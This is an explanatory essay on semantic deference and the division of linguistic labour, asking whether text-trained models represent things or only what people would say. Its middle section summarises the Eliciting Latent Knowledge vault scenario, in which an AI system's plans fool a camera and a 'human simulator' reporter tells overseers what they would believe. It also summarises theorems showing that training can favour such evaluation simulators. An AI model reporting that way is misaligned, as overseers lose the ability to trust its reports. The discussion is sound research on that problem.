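# Semantic deference and the division of linguistic labour in text-trained models

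## What is the difference between representing the world and representing what people would say?

Semantic deference means letting other people settle what one's words refer to. Most English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet when they say "elm" they are talking about elms, because they share the word with people who can tell. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour: a whole community uses a word, but only some members need to be able to recognise what it applies to. Philosophers developed the idea for human speakers, and it now also appears in discussions of text-trained models, which are neural networks whose knowledge comes mainly from learning to predict human text. Training gives such a model a great deal of evidence about what people say, but whether the model thereby also represents the things they talk about is a further question. The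 answer matters to anyone who wants to ask a model about something they cannot check themselves.

### Learning from text

The training text comes mostly from the web. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the usual mixture as an archive of billions of web pages, to which developers add computer code, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia. Dolma, an openly published collection, holds three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and 85.3% of it is web pages. Barolo notes that many current models also learn from images, audio and video. These may give them other links to the world, so the philosophical question is sharpest for models trained on text alone.

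Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate the training step with the words "The cat is on the". The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, including "mat". Its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, start out random, so its first guesses are no better than chance. The training procedure compares each guess with the token that actually followed and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After billions of such steps, the model can continue almost any text fluently.

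OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in the training text carry no "true/false" labels, and that the model receives only examples of fluent language. A sentence with an error shapes the parameters in the same way as a correct one. If most people who write about a subject make the same mistake, the best prediction of what comes next will usually contain it.

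Developers commonly add a later training stage in which people rank the model's answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers use its scores to train the first model further. This adds a standard other than likelihood, but the standard is still human judgement, because raters can only reward answers that look right to them.

A model turns input text into output text by computing with long lists of numbers called activations. An internal state is a pattern in these numbers that may carry content. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an example. Researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found one pattern for Dallas being in Texas and another for Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the "Texas"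 pattern with a "California" pattern, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The pattern therefore helped produce the answer, and the model was not just repeating a memorised question and answer.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a newer method for putting activations into readable English. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, so the researchers read them for recurring themes and look for independent support.

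Neither method settles whether a pattern labelled "Texas" stands for Texas or for something about how people use the word "Texas". In either case, swapping it for the California pattern should produce "Sacramento".

### Content, reference and truth

Cognitive scientists call part of a system a representation when it stands for something, often something outside the system. What it stands for is its content. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, content can be a thing or a kind of thing, such as dogs for the concept *dog*, or a whole state of affairs, such as that a cab is approaching. Only the second type of content can be true or false.

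Reference is the relation between a word, or an internal state, and the thing in the world it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) gives the example of a speaker who knows two men called Boris, a friend and the former British prime minister, and says "Boris likes to party". If the speaker is referring to the politician, whether the remark is true depends on the politician's habits, not the friend's.

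An account of representation has to allow for error. A red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp can cause the same state. If the state's content were whatever caused it, that content would be "a red wall, or a white wall in red light", and nobody could be wrong about the colour of a wall. An account also has to let a state be about distant things, not only its immediate cause. Many neuroscientists want to say that activity in one visual area of the brain represents the yellow of a cab, although the signal reached that area through other brain areas.

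This second requirement is the difficult one for a text-trained model, because people and their sentences stand between the model and the cab. An internal state of the model might represent the cab, or it might represent what people would write about the cab. Content about words and their users is called metalinguistic. "This is an elm" and "experts would call this an elm" are true in nearly all the same circumstances, but when the experts are wrong, one is true and the other is false.

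### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this contrast with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it while someone tampers with the camera, and the footage looks just as good.

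The predictor must somehow keep track of the tampering to predict the footage correctly in the tampering case, because the tampering is why the camera still shows a diamond. To access this information, the owners train an extra component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in plain language.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that might result. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and answers based on where it is. The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The translator reports what a human "should believe" and the simulator what a human "would believe". Asked whether the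 diamond is still on the pedestal, they answer as follows.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond visibly stolen | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, camera tampered with undetectably | No | Yes |

People supply the answers used for training, and sensible developers would use only cases in which they are confident of what happened. In those cases it is clear whether the diamond is still there, so both reporters get a perfect score and training favours neither. If the labellers mistakenly call a stolen diamond safe, training favours the simulator, because it repeats their mistake while the translator correctly reports the theft.

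The difference matters because the owner asks when she cannot see for herself. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which it is gone. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, because it answers from the footage alone. In effect, it tells the owner what she would already conclude. It also does harm, because the system is searching for plans that look good and this kind of reporter would approve the ones that fool the camera. Someone who asks a text-trained model about a drug could be in a similar position if the medical literature on that drug is mistaken.

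Better labels solve only part of the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider asking a trusted person to operate the vault, tamper with the camera herself and label the footage based on what she knows she did. This would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates an extremely thorough viewer who checks for every trick a human could have thought of. That reporter gives wrong answers once the system finds a trick that depends on physics no human understands. This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would produce, and they do not estimate how likely the bad one is.

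Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the worry into a pair of theorems. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches the system's own best estimate of the facts. For a question about some variable Y, the answer y is honest when, for every alternative value ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the system observes),

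where the probabilities come from the system's own model of the world. An *evaluation simulator* gives a different answer, the best guess available from what the *evaluator* observes. One of their examples is a system that learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, "predict whether the code works" and "predict what the engineer would say" are equally good policies during training. They diverge on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to spot.

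Their first theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the mistakes follow a pattern that a system can learn, every system that is fully capable at the training task is an evaluation simulator. The second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. In this case training *may* still produce the simulator, provided the method does not favour any one of the systems that perform equally well. But a method that assessed a system's internal states as well as its behaviour could in principle favour the honest system, and Friedl and colleagues list this kind of feedback among the approaches worth trying.

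A text-trained model is a harder case than the vault because of what it learns from. The vault's predictor learns from footage that the diamond itself helps to cause, whereas a text-trained model learns from sentences, most of which exist because somebody looked, formed a judgement and wrote it down. Imitating people is an unwanted shortcut in the vault, where it appears when people label the answers, but predicting what people write is the text-trained model's actual task. The model may still represent more than what people would write, since keeping track of elms may help it predict sentences about elms, much as the predictor needed to keep track of tampering. But if people also answer a question correctly, the model's correct answer is little evidence of which kind of representation produced it.

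### Borrowed reference and borrowed error

The discussion so far has assumed that representing what people would say falls short of representing the world. Externalists, who hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, have a reason to doubt this, because people rely on other speakers to refer to much of what they talk about. Putnam argued this with his example of elms, and Tyler Burge with that of a patient who misunderstands the word "arthritis". Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply the idea to models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. They argue that the text a model learns from has a history of use that leads back to real things, and that this may be enough to connect the model's words to those things, even if the model has no access to that history. The more general proposal under examination is that if people's own words connect to the world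 through other speakers, a model of what speakers would say may connect to it too. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), for instance, disputes this on the ground that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to defer. The stronger claim that there is no contrast at all between truth and human belief would need a separate argument.

The proposal is about what words refer to, not whether the things said with them are true. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano comes from one sentence, which credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano. If his word "Peano" had referred to Gödel, the claim would have been true. Ants whose tracks in the sand happened to form the same sentence would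 have said nothing. Luke got both the name's reference and the error from the same source. If a model learns from that sentence and then outputs it, the output is not a truth about Peano, whether or not the proposal is right. If the proposal is right, the output is false, like Luke's claim; if it is wrong, the model may be closer to the ants.

The same holds in the vault example. Suppose that both reporters use "diamond" to refer to the diamond. After the theft, the direct translator's "no" is true and the human simulator's "yes" is false, even though both answers concern the same stone. Borrowing reference from people therefore doesn't remove the disagreement. Friedl and colleagues assume shared reference, since every question in their setting picks out a variable in a language common to developers and system, and their theorems hold under that assumption. The human simulator adopts people's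 verdict as well as their vocabulary. Philosophers distinguish epistemic deference, which is letting others settle what one believes, from semantic deference. A gardener can let botanists settle what "elm" refers to and still think they have misidentified the tree by her gate.

The simulator's answer, "yes", is false after the theft, but the internal state behind it may be accurate. If the content of that state is "a viewer would conclude that the diamond is there", it is accurate, because a viewer would conclude that. If its content is "the diamond is there", it is false too. The simulator behaves the same way in both cases, so whether it is wrong about the diamond or right about the viewer depends on what fixes the content of its internal states.

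## How can people refer to things they cannot identify?

On a traditional view, a word refers to whatever fits the description its speaker has in mind. Someone who thinks of Aristotle as the teacher of Alexander the Great uses "Aristotle" to refer to whoever taught Alexander. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell both held views of this kind, which explain how a speaker can refer to a man who died more than two thousand years ago. But these views leave little room for speakers to borrow reference from one another, because they imply that a speaker who cannot describe a thing well enough to single it out does not refer to it. In the 1970s Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge each described speakers who seem to refer to things they cannot single out by description.

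### Ignorance and error about names

By 1970, when Kripke gave his lectures on the subject at Princeton, many philosophers preferred a looser version, the cluster theory, which no longer requires any single description to be right. The speaker's beliefs about the bearer of a name work like votes, some perhaps weightier than others, and the name refers to whoever wins. Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, breaks the theory into separate theses. For a speaker who uses the name "X", the central ones are these:

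- The speaker believes that some of the properties she associates with X belong to exactly one individual.
- If one individual has most of these properties, suitably weighted, then "X" refers to that individual.
- If no individual wins the vote, "X" refers to nothing.
- The speaker knows, without having to investigate, that X has most of these properties if X exists.

Kripke uses the physicist Richard Feynman as a counterexample to the first thesis. A person in the street may know only that Feynman is a physicist "or something", and may realise that this doesn't distinguish him from other physicists. Kripke thinks the person still uses "Feynman" as a name for Feynman. Other people have a description that seems to single someone out but is circular. They say that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity, and when asked what that theory is, they say it is Einstein's.

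The counterexample to the second thesis is the most famous. Many people know just one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. On the cluster theory, these people refer to Schmidt when they say "Gödel", because Schmidt is the one who fits the description. Kripke judges that they refer to Gödel and believe something false about him.

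The Schmidt story is fiction, but Kripke adds real cases. Many people think of Peano as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers, which in fact came from Dedekind. Kripke also often used to hear that Einstein's greatest achievement was inventing the atomic bomb. The third thesis fails in a similar way. Kripke reports that biblical scholars think Jonah existed, although perhaps nobody was ever swallowed by a big fish or went to preach at Nineveh. If the second and third theses hold of a particular name only by luck, its users can hardly know the fourth without investigating.

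A defender might turn instead to a metalinguistic, or at least social, description of what other people think. Perhaps "Gödel" refers to the man to whom most people attribute the incompleteness proof. This handles the Schmidt story correctly. Kripke objects that a speaker may have picked up the old mistake about Peano after everyone else has learned to credit Dedekind, and the new description would then make his word "Peano" refer to Dedekind. His more serious objection is that the account is circular. People can attribute a proof to Gödel only if something already makes their word refer to him. If every member of the community means by "Gödel" the man to whom the community attributes the proof, nobody has yet attributed it to anyone. A community therefore cannot refer only by representing what others would say, although some of its members might still refer that way.

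Kripke allows that descriptions sometimes fix reference. The astronomer Le Verrier could name Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet responsible for certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. Such cases usually occur when somebody introduces a name, and they are a poor model of how later speakers use it to refer. All of this relies on readers sharing Kripke's judgement about who is referring to whom, as most philosophers of language appear to do. Pepp (2016), in *What Determines the Reference of Names?*, calls it "fairly widely accepted" that a name can refer without its user meeting the kind of requirement Frege and Russell imposed.

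### Elm, gold and water

Putnam made the corresponding case for common nouns in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He argued against a pair of assumptions. The first is that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, one a person could be in no matter what existed outside her. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. Together they entail that if two speakers are in the same psychological state, a word must be true of the same things when either of them uses it.

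Putnam used elms as a counterexample to the view that a speaker's psychological state determines what his words refer to, and concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head". He admitted that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech, although the two words referred to different trees. Even if the two concepts differed in some hidden way, we can imagine a molecule-for-molecule double of Putnam living where people use the two words the other way round. The double would be in the same psychological state, but he would be talking about beeches when he said "elm".

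People can refer to things they cannot identify by relying on others who can. Putnam compares a community to a factory in which some people have the job of wearing gold rings, others sell them, and others tell whether a metal really is gold. Everyone who cares about gold has to acquire the word "gold", but only the last group needs to know how to recognise the metal, and a buyer in doubt can ask them. Putnam compares some words to a hammer, which one person can use alone, and others to a steamship, which needs a crew.

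He hypothesised that every human linguistic community divides its labour in this way for at least some terms, through structured cooperation between speakers who know the criteria and speakers who do not. He offered no survey of languages to support this. He thought that some words, such as "chair", involved no such division, and he wanted sociolinguists to find out whether very small, simple societies were also exceptions.

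Putnam uses Twin Earth to argue that what a word refers to can also depend on the speaker's surroundings. Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but something with a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. The two liquids look and taste the same, and in 1750 no expert on either planet knows enough chemistry to distinguish them. Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth can be duplicates in everything they think and feel, yet Putnam holds that Oscar₁'s word "water" is true of H₂O and Oscar₂'s of XYZ, because those are the liquids around them. When a speaker points to a glass and says "this is water", she means to pick out whatever is the same liquid as most of what her community has been calling "water", though scientists may take a long time to find out what makes two samples the same liquid.

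Putnam applied this to gold as well. Suppose a piece of metal passed every test available to Archimedes but differed from gold in its structure. He would have called it by his Greek word for gold and, according to Putnam, he would have been wrong. The word's extension has stayed more or less fixed for two thousand years while the tests have improved. On this account, experts are a community's best means of recognising gold, but their opinion does not make anything gold. A speaker's reference therefore depends on two things outside the speaker, which Putnam calls the contributions of society and of the real world.

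### What the lay speaker still has to know

Putnam still thought that what a speaker knows matters. He proposed describing a word's meaning with at least four components. Syntactic markers give its grammatical category. Semantic markers place it in a broad, stable class such as animal or period of time. The stereotype is the conventional idea of what a typical instance is like. The fourth component is the extension. For "water" he gives roughly the following description, and says that the Twin Earth word would differ only in the final row.

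| Component | "Water" on Earth | "Water" on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic markers | Mass noun, concrete | Mass noun, concrete |
| Semantic markers | Natural kind, liquid | Natural kind, liquid |
| Stereotype | Colourless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching | Colourless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching |
| Extension | H₂O, give or take impurities | XYZ, give or take impurities |

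Only the first three rows describe what an individual speaker has mastered. Writing "H₂O" in the last row, the extension, does not imply that the speaker, or even her society, knows any chemistry. By including the extension in the meaning, Putnam kept the assumption that meaning determines extension but gave up the assumption that meaning is a psychological state. He accepted the odd consequence that someone may know both the English word "beech" and the German word "Buche" without knowing that they have exactly the same meaning.

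Putnam requires lay speakers to know at least a word's stereotype. English speakers must know that tigers are big striped cats, and someone who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not acquired the word. The standard for "elm" is much lower. Its stereotype is little more than that of a common deciduous tree, and speakers do not have to know the shape of the leaves. For "molybdenum" it may be enough to know that it is a metal. Putnam imagines a tribe that expects everyone to tell elms from beeches and would say that an ordinary English speaker does not know what an elm is. A stereotype does not have to be true of every instance, since there are albino tigers, and it can be badly wrong, as the old stereotype of witches was.

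The minimum is mainly a condition for counting as having the word, rather than what connects the word to its extension. Putnam considers a speaker who knows only that tigers are physical objects. When this speaker says "Give me a tiger", the word still has the set of tigers as its extension, though others would say that he does not know what it means. Putnam also denies that a word keeps its standard extension however a speaker uses it, but he does not say exactly where the limit lies. Proper names require less knowledge, and a speaker can use "Sanders" correctly while knowing nothing about its bearer except the name.

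### Arthritis in the thigh

Putnam's examples mostly concern what words refer to, and a reader could accept them while still believing that the two Oscars have the same thoughts. Burge (1979) argued in *Individualism and the mental* that thoughts depend on the community too. His argument has three steps.

In the first, a patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He believes he has had it for years, that it is worse in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than cancer of the liver. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up his view, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

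In the second step, we imagine the same patient in a different community. His body, his history, his pains, the word forms he hears and utters, and his dispositions to behave are exactly as before until he speaks to the doctor. The only difference is that "arthritis", as doctors and informed laypeople use it and dictionaries define it in this community, covers various rheumatoid ailments, including ones outside the joints. Later writers often call this broader condition "tharthritis".

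In the third step, Burge argues that the patient has no beliefs about arthritis in the imagined community. No word he knows there means arthritis, and it is hard to see where he could have picked up the concept. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which may well be true, whereas the belief he has in the actual community is false. The patient himself is the same in both cases but his beliefs differ, so facts about him in isolation do not determine what he believes.

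Burge argues that the contents of thought are not internal, because two people can be alike in themselves and still think different things. He also remarks that the experiment can run in reverse, starting with a patient who uses "arthritis" correctly and then placing him in a community that uses the word more widely. If that is right, what people think depends on their community even when they have made no mistake. Unlike Putnam's argument, Burge's does not assume a hidden structure, as in water or gold, because the two communities differ only in verbal convention. A later example, about sofas, extends the argument to someone who doubts what everyone else accepts.

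Burge's conclusion partly revises Putnam's slogan. *Foundations of Mind*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his collected essays, explains that for Burge meanings are in the head after all, but external reality partly determines which meanings they are. In *Other Bodies*, Burge returned to Twin Earth and argued that the Oscars' thoughts differ as well as their words. Not all externalists accept this argument. Dierig (2025), in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, rejects it but thinks Putnam's example supports a better one for the same conclusion.

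### Wrong about the thigh, or about the word

Internalists, including Kent Bach, Brian Loar and Tim Crane, dispute the third step in different ways. Crane developed the reply that the patient has a deviant concept. In both communities, when he says "arthritis", he has in mind the broader disease, tharthritis. His belief about his thigh may then be true even in the actual community. His mistake is about English, since he wrongly believes that "arthritis" is the word for what he has.

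Burge's answer starts from how the patient responds when the doctor corrects him. The patient concludes that he was wrong about his thigh and asks what else could be the matter with it. He does not claim that he was right about his thigh and merely picked the wrong word. Burge grants that some errors are so gross that listeners do reinterpret the speaker. If someone says he had an orangutan for breakfast but thinks an orangutan is a kind of fruit drink, nobody credits him with a belief about apes. But people make smaller errors constantly, and others normally take them at their word. The patient may also have a false belief about the word "arthritis", but Burge does not see why it should replace his false belief about the disease. The philosopher Henry Jackman notes that anyone who insists that the patient means tharthritis in both communities must say that he applied his word correctly in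 the actual one, and that the ordinary practice of correcting him rests on a mistake.

In his arthritis thought experiment, Burge stipulates that the patient has the same dispositions in both communities, including a readiness to accept correction. Crane objects that a disposition the patient has in both communities cannot explain why he has the concept of arthritis in only one. Burge's defenders can answer that the patient is ready to be corrected by whoever knows the word, and that those people use it differently in each community. This leaves open whether his word could borrow its reference without any such readiness on his part.

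Gabriel Segal raised a difficulty about rationality. To a doctor, "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints" express the same concept. If the patient gets the doctor's concept along with each expression, he too has only one concept. Yet he sincerely says that he has arthritis in his thigh and would deny that he has an inflammation of the joints there, without being irrational. Segal infers that the patient has two concepts where the doctor has one. An externalist can reply with Putnam's example of a bilingual speaker who does not know that "beech" and "Buche" mean the same, but she must still explain how the patient's two ways of thinking differ, and that explanation might well refer to something internal.

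Loar's reply uses this. He accepts that we can correctly report the patient as believing that he has arthritis in his thigh, but denies that such reports capture the kind of content that matters for explaining behaviour. Suppose an Englishman believes that he has arthritis in his ankles. He moves to France, hears about "arthrite" without realising that it is the same disease, and comes to believe that he has that in his ankles too. The English report "he believes that he has arthritis in his ankles" describes both beliefs, although they play different parts in his thinking. McKinsey, another critic of Burge, also concludes that the arthritis case poses no serious problem for individualism, the view that Burge was attacking.

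Loar's position seems the more defensible form of internalism, because it does not require telling the patient and his doctor that they have misunderstood their own conversation. Loar can accept that the patient's word refers to arthritis and that "I have arthritis in my thigh" is false. He and the externalist then disagree only about whether the patient's thought also has some narrower content that he would share with his double. Defenders of the deviant-concept reply concede much less. Their reply raises a choice like the one over the human simulator in the vault, whose internal state might be wrong about the diamond or right about what a viewer would conclude. Philosophers remain divided. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, reports a 2009 survey in which only a bare majority of philosophers described themselves as externalists.

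### How a name gets passed on

The cases so far show that speakers refer to things they cannot identify, but not in any detail how they do so. Kripke sketched a mechanism for names. Parents name their baby and talk about the child to their friends, other people meet the child, and the name spreads from one speaker to the next as if along a chain. Someone at the far end who has overheard talk of Feynman can refer to him because a chain of communication leads back to him, even if she has forgotten where she heard the name.

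It also makes no difference if she misremembers who she got the name from. Strawson had suggested in a footnote that one speaker's reference may borrow its credentials from another's. Kripke thought this insightful, but Strawson still required the speaker to have a description, such as "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'". Suppose a speaker got the name from people talking about the Roman orator but thinks he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. On Strawson's proposal, the speaker refers to the spy. Kripke says he refers to the orator, because reference depends on the actual chain through which the name reached him, whatever he believes about it.

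The chain works only if someone introduces the name, by pointing or by a description, and each later speaker intends, on learning it, to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If Kripke hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark, his new use of it is still causally connected to the emperor but does not refer to him. Kripke denied that these conditions amounted to a complete theory. If a teacher picks the name "George Smith" at random, which happens to be his neighbour's, and tells a class that George Smith squared the circle, it is unclear whether the pupils then believe anything about the neighbour. Children's use of "Santa Claus" probably doesn't refer to the saint from whom the name derives.

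Putnam regarded Kripke's chain as a special case of social cooperation in fixing reference. Unlike his own examples, the chain requires no living experts, so people can go on talking about Cicero even if nobody can recognise him. Some philosophers agree that names do not work by description but still reject the view that a name refers by tracing back to its introduction. Devitt (2025), in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, answers one of them, Pepp, who belongs to a group influenced by Keith Donnellan. In an earlier paper, Pepp separates two claims that Frege and Russell ran together: that a name refers to something because the speaker is thinking of it, and that thinking of something requires being able to work out which thing it is. Rejecting the second does not by itself refute the first, so what a name refers to might still depend on what its user has in mind.

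### Producers and consumers

Gareth Evans thought that Kripke's picture left out the difference between people who know a name's bearer and people who have only heard of it. *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names* (Sainsbury 2025) sets out the account Evans gave in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), which calls the first group producers and the second consumers. Producers, such as a child's family and friends, have dealings with the bearer from time to time and use the name in those dealings. Consumers have no such dealings, so they cannot introduce new information about the bearer and must rely on what the producers gather. They can still use the name to refer to the bearer, and a person can become a consumer just by hearing a few sentences that contain the name.

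The distinction helps with a case that Evans raised against Kripke. Marco Polo heard the name "Madagascar" from people who used it for a place on the African mainland, but he misunderstood and applied it to the island. He presumably intended to use it as they did, so a simple chain would lead back to the mainland, but today's users plainly refer to the island. If we give weight to producers, we can say that the name came to refer to what later producers were dealing with. Sainsbury denies that any name changed its reference. He thinks Marco Polo tried to join an existing practice, failed, and accidentally started a new one with a name that sounds the same. On either view, a speaker can intend to use a name as their source does and fail.

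Evans also distinguished referring from thinking. He held that to think about an object, one must be able to distinguish it from all others, which he called Russell's Principle. Kripke's speaker in the street cannot do this for Feynman. According to Evans, she says something about Feynman and refers to him, but does not have a thought about him. If so, borrowing a name would let people refer to its bearer but not think about it. Sainsbury finds this unbelievable. If a lecturer gives beginners the name by telling them that David Hume was an eighteenth-century philosopher, Evans would have to divide their essays into those that express thoughts about Hume and those that merely refer to him, and Sainsbury sees no such difference. He adds that Burge's patient borrows a thought about arthritis, and not just the word, so Evans must explain why names should be different. This seems right as far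 as it goes, though it will not persuade anyone who was unconvinced by Burge.

A practice can also outlive its producers, as happened long ago with "Cicero" and "Aristotle". On Evans's account, only consumers then remain, and the name still refers to the person the producers knew by it. Consumers can pass on, lose or garble the information the producers supplied, and a historian who finds an old letter can recover some of what was lost. But nobody can go back to Cicero for new information or to check a story about him. If a falsehood about him entered the record early enough and left no trace of its origin, later speakers would repeat it indefinitely, and it would still be about Cicero.

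## Does borrowing a word's reference require deferring to anyone?

Kripke's chain of communication requires someone who learns a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Many philosophers also read Putnam and Burge as requiring speakers who cannot recognise gold or define arthritis to defer to the people who can. If either condition is right, borrowing a word's reference from other speakers requires a certain attitude towards them as well as a causal connection, so it matters whether models have referential intentions.

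There are three positions:

- *Expert deference*: for some words, speakers who are not experts must defer to the experts in order to use the word competently and share its content with them.
- *Communal deference*: to use a word with the reference it has in a language, a speaker must intend to use it with that reference. No experts need be involved.
- *No deference*: causal and historical connections between speakers can secure a shared reference, and no particular attitude is required.

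In *Reference without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch defend the third position, which they call pure externalism. Kripke argued that people can refer to the same thing without sharing any beliefs about it. Cappelen and Deutsch think that requiring speakers to defer brings back the kind of requirement for shared beliefs that Kripke had removed.

Communal deference has several versions. Kripke's version concerns the moment a speaker learns a name and the person she learns it from. A more general version requires only that the speaker intend, at some point, to use the word with the reference it has in her language. Sainsbury and Michael Tye, in a 2012 book, model deference as recognising that others already use a concept and wanting to use the same one, though they admit that this makes it sound too intellectual. De Brabanter and Leclercq, in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism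 to Metasemantic Disagreement*, observe that speakers who only half understand a word usually intend to use it in the same sense as everyone else, and that they then express the community's meaning rather than their own imperfect one. This observation suggests that deference is common and works, but not that it is necessary.

Expert and communal deference are both semantic. Cappelen and Deutsch accept epistemic deference to experts, but they think it has no place in a theory of meaning. Semantic and epistemic deference can each occur without the other. A gardener who thinks that botanists have misidentified her tree contradicts them only if her word "elm" refers to what theirs does. A patient might believe everything a specialist in Beijing tells her about arthritis through an interpreter, although that specialist does not help determine what an English word means.

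### What Putnam and Burge asked of speakers

The word "deference" does not occur in Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" or, according to Cappelen and Deutsch, in Burge's "Individualism and the mental". They find two relevant claims in Putnam: that a person can use "gold" competently without being able to recognise gold, and that the community as a whole can recognise it. They doubt the second claim, since people could talk about COVID before anyone knew how to recognise every case. Neither claim is about the attitude someone buying a ring must have towards the people who test the metal. Putnam does write that the buyer can "rely on" a special group of speakers, but Cappelen and Deutsch take him to mean only that a buyer who wants to know whether the ring is gold may have to ask, which would be epistemic deference.

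The absence of a word proves little by itself. In *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, Thuns also notes the absence but still treats the division of linguistic labour as an example of semantic deference. But Putnam's cases seem to favour Cappelen and Deutsch. In one, a speaker who knows only that tigers are physical objects can ask for a tiger, and the word has its usual extension. That doesn't appear to depend on whether he would defer to a zoologist.

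Cappelen and Deutsch focus on the second step of Burge's thought experiment, where he stipulates that the imagined community applies "arthritis" more widely. They argue that the thought experiment works just as well with a proper name. Suppose Max knows a doorman in Hoboken by name and knows almost nothing else about him. If the doorman's identical twin had received that name and taken that job, Max could have learned the name in exactly the same way, and he would now be talking about the twin. This argument has the same structure as Burge's but involves no experts, since parents can introduce a word as well as doctors can.

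Burge's text mostly supports them. The people whose usage differs between the two communities are "physicians, lexicographers, and informed laymen", a much wider group than rheumatologists. Burge adds that the patient could have found the doctor's correction in any dictionary. He also remarks in passing that the patient could have dropped dead when he first voiced his fear. So the patient does not need to accept correction, or even hear it, for his thoughts to differ between the two communities.

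But a man who dies before his doctor can answer may still have been ready to accept the answer, and the remark about dropping dead does not rule that out. When Burge answers critics who think the patient had tharthritis in mind, he also appeals to the patient's acceptance of correction as evidence of what the patient believed. It might be only evidence, and the patient could have had the belief without accepting correction, just as people can have a cold without coughing. Cappelen and Deutsch are right that Burge's thought experiment doesn't make deference a condition of meaning, but they go too far when they say that he doesn't think deference is "in any way relevant".

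*Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood* contrasts two interpretations of the doctor's correction. On the first, the patient had no beliefs about arthritis, not even true ones about his knees, until the doctor explained the word and changed his understanding. On the second, the deference interpretation, his beliefs were about arthritis from the start. The first is hard to reconcile with Burge's opening description, in which the patient has many true beliefs about the arthritis he has had for years. But a pure externalist can reject the first interpretation without accepting deference, by saying that the patient had those beliefs all along and got them by picking up an English word.

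### Who is the expert on "arthritis"?

Deference to experts might still be a good idea even if Putnam and Burge did not require it. Cappelen and Deutsch argue that defenders of deference cannot say who the experts are. For "arthritis", one candidate is anyone who knows a lot about the disease, but this includes doctors who speak only Mandarin and have never come across the word. Another is a linguist who knows the word's history and grammar but may be as confused about the disease as any layperson.

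Deferring to someone with both kinds of knowledge, such as an ordinary English-speaking doctor, doesn't work either, because an expert on a disease can still be wrong about what its English name covers. A world authority on arthritis might speak English as a second language and wrongly think that "arthritis" includes conditions outside the joints. Her mistake would not change what the word means for everyone else. We could exclude her by counting only experts who use the word correctly, but then the word must already have a correct use that the experts don't determine.

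A defender could reply that lay speakers defer to specialists as a group, so one person's mistake makes no difference. This answers the case of the authority who misunderstands English, but not another of Cappelen and Deutsch's cases, in which the leading English-speaking specialists all use a Latin term among themselves and are careless with "arthritis". The people who know most about the disease would then be poor guides to the word. The circularity also resembles the one Kripke found in the proposal that "Gödel" refers to the man to whom most people attribute the incompleteness proof, since both proposals use a fact about reference to explain reference.

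### Speakers who do not defer to experts

Cappelen and Deutsch also offer counterexamples, modelled on Kripke's arguments from ignorance and error. Some people want to defer to experts on arthritis but think the experts are religious gurus. Others pick the right experts but misunderstand deference, perhaps thinking it means saying yes to whatever the expert says. Both groups can still use "arthritis" to refer to arthritis. Cappelen and Deutsch suspect that the first mistake is normal, and that more people defer to non-experts than to experts.

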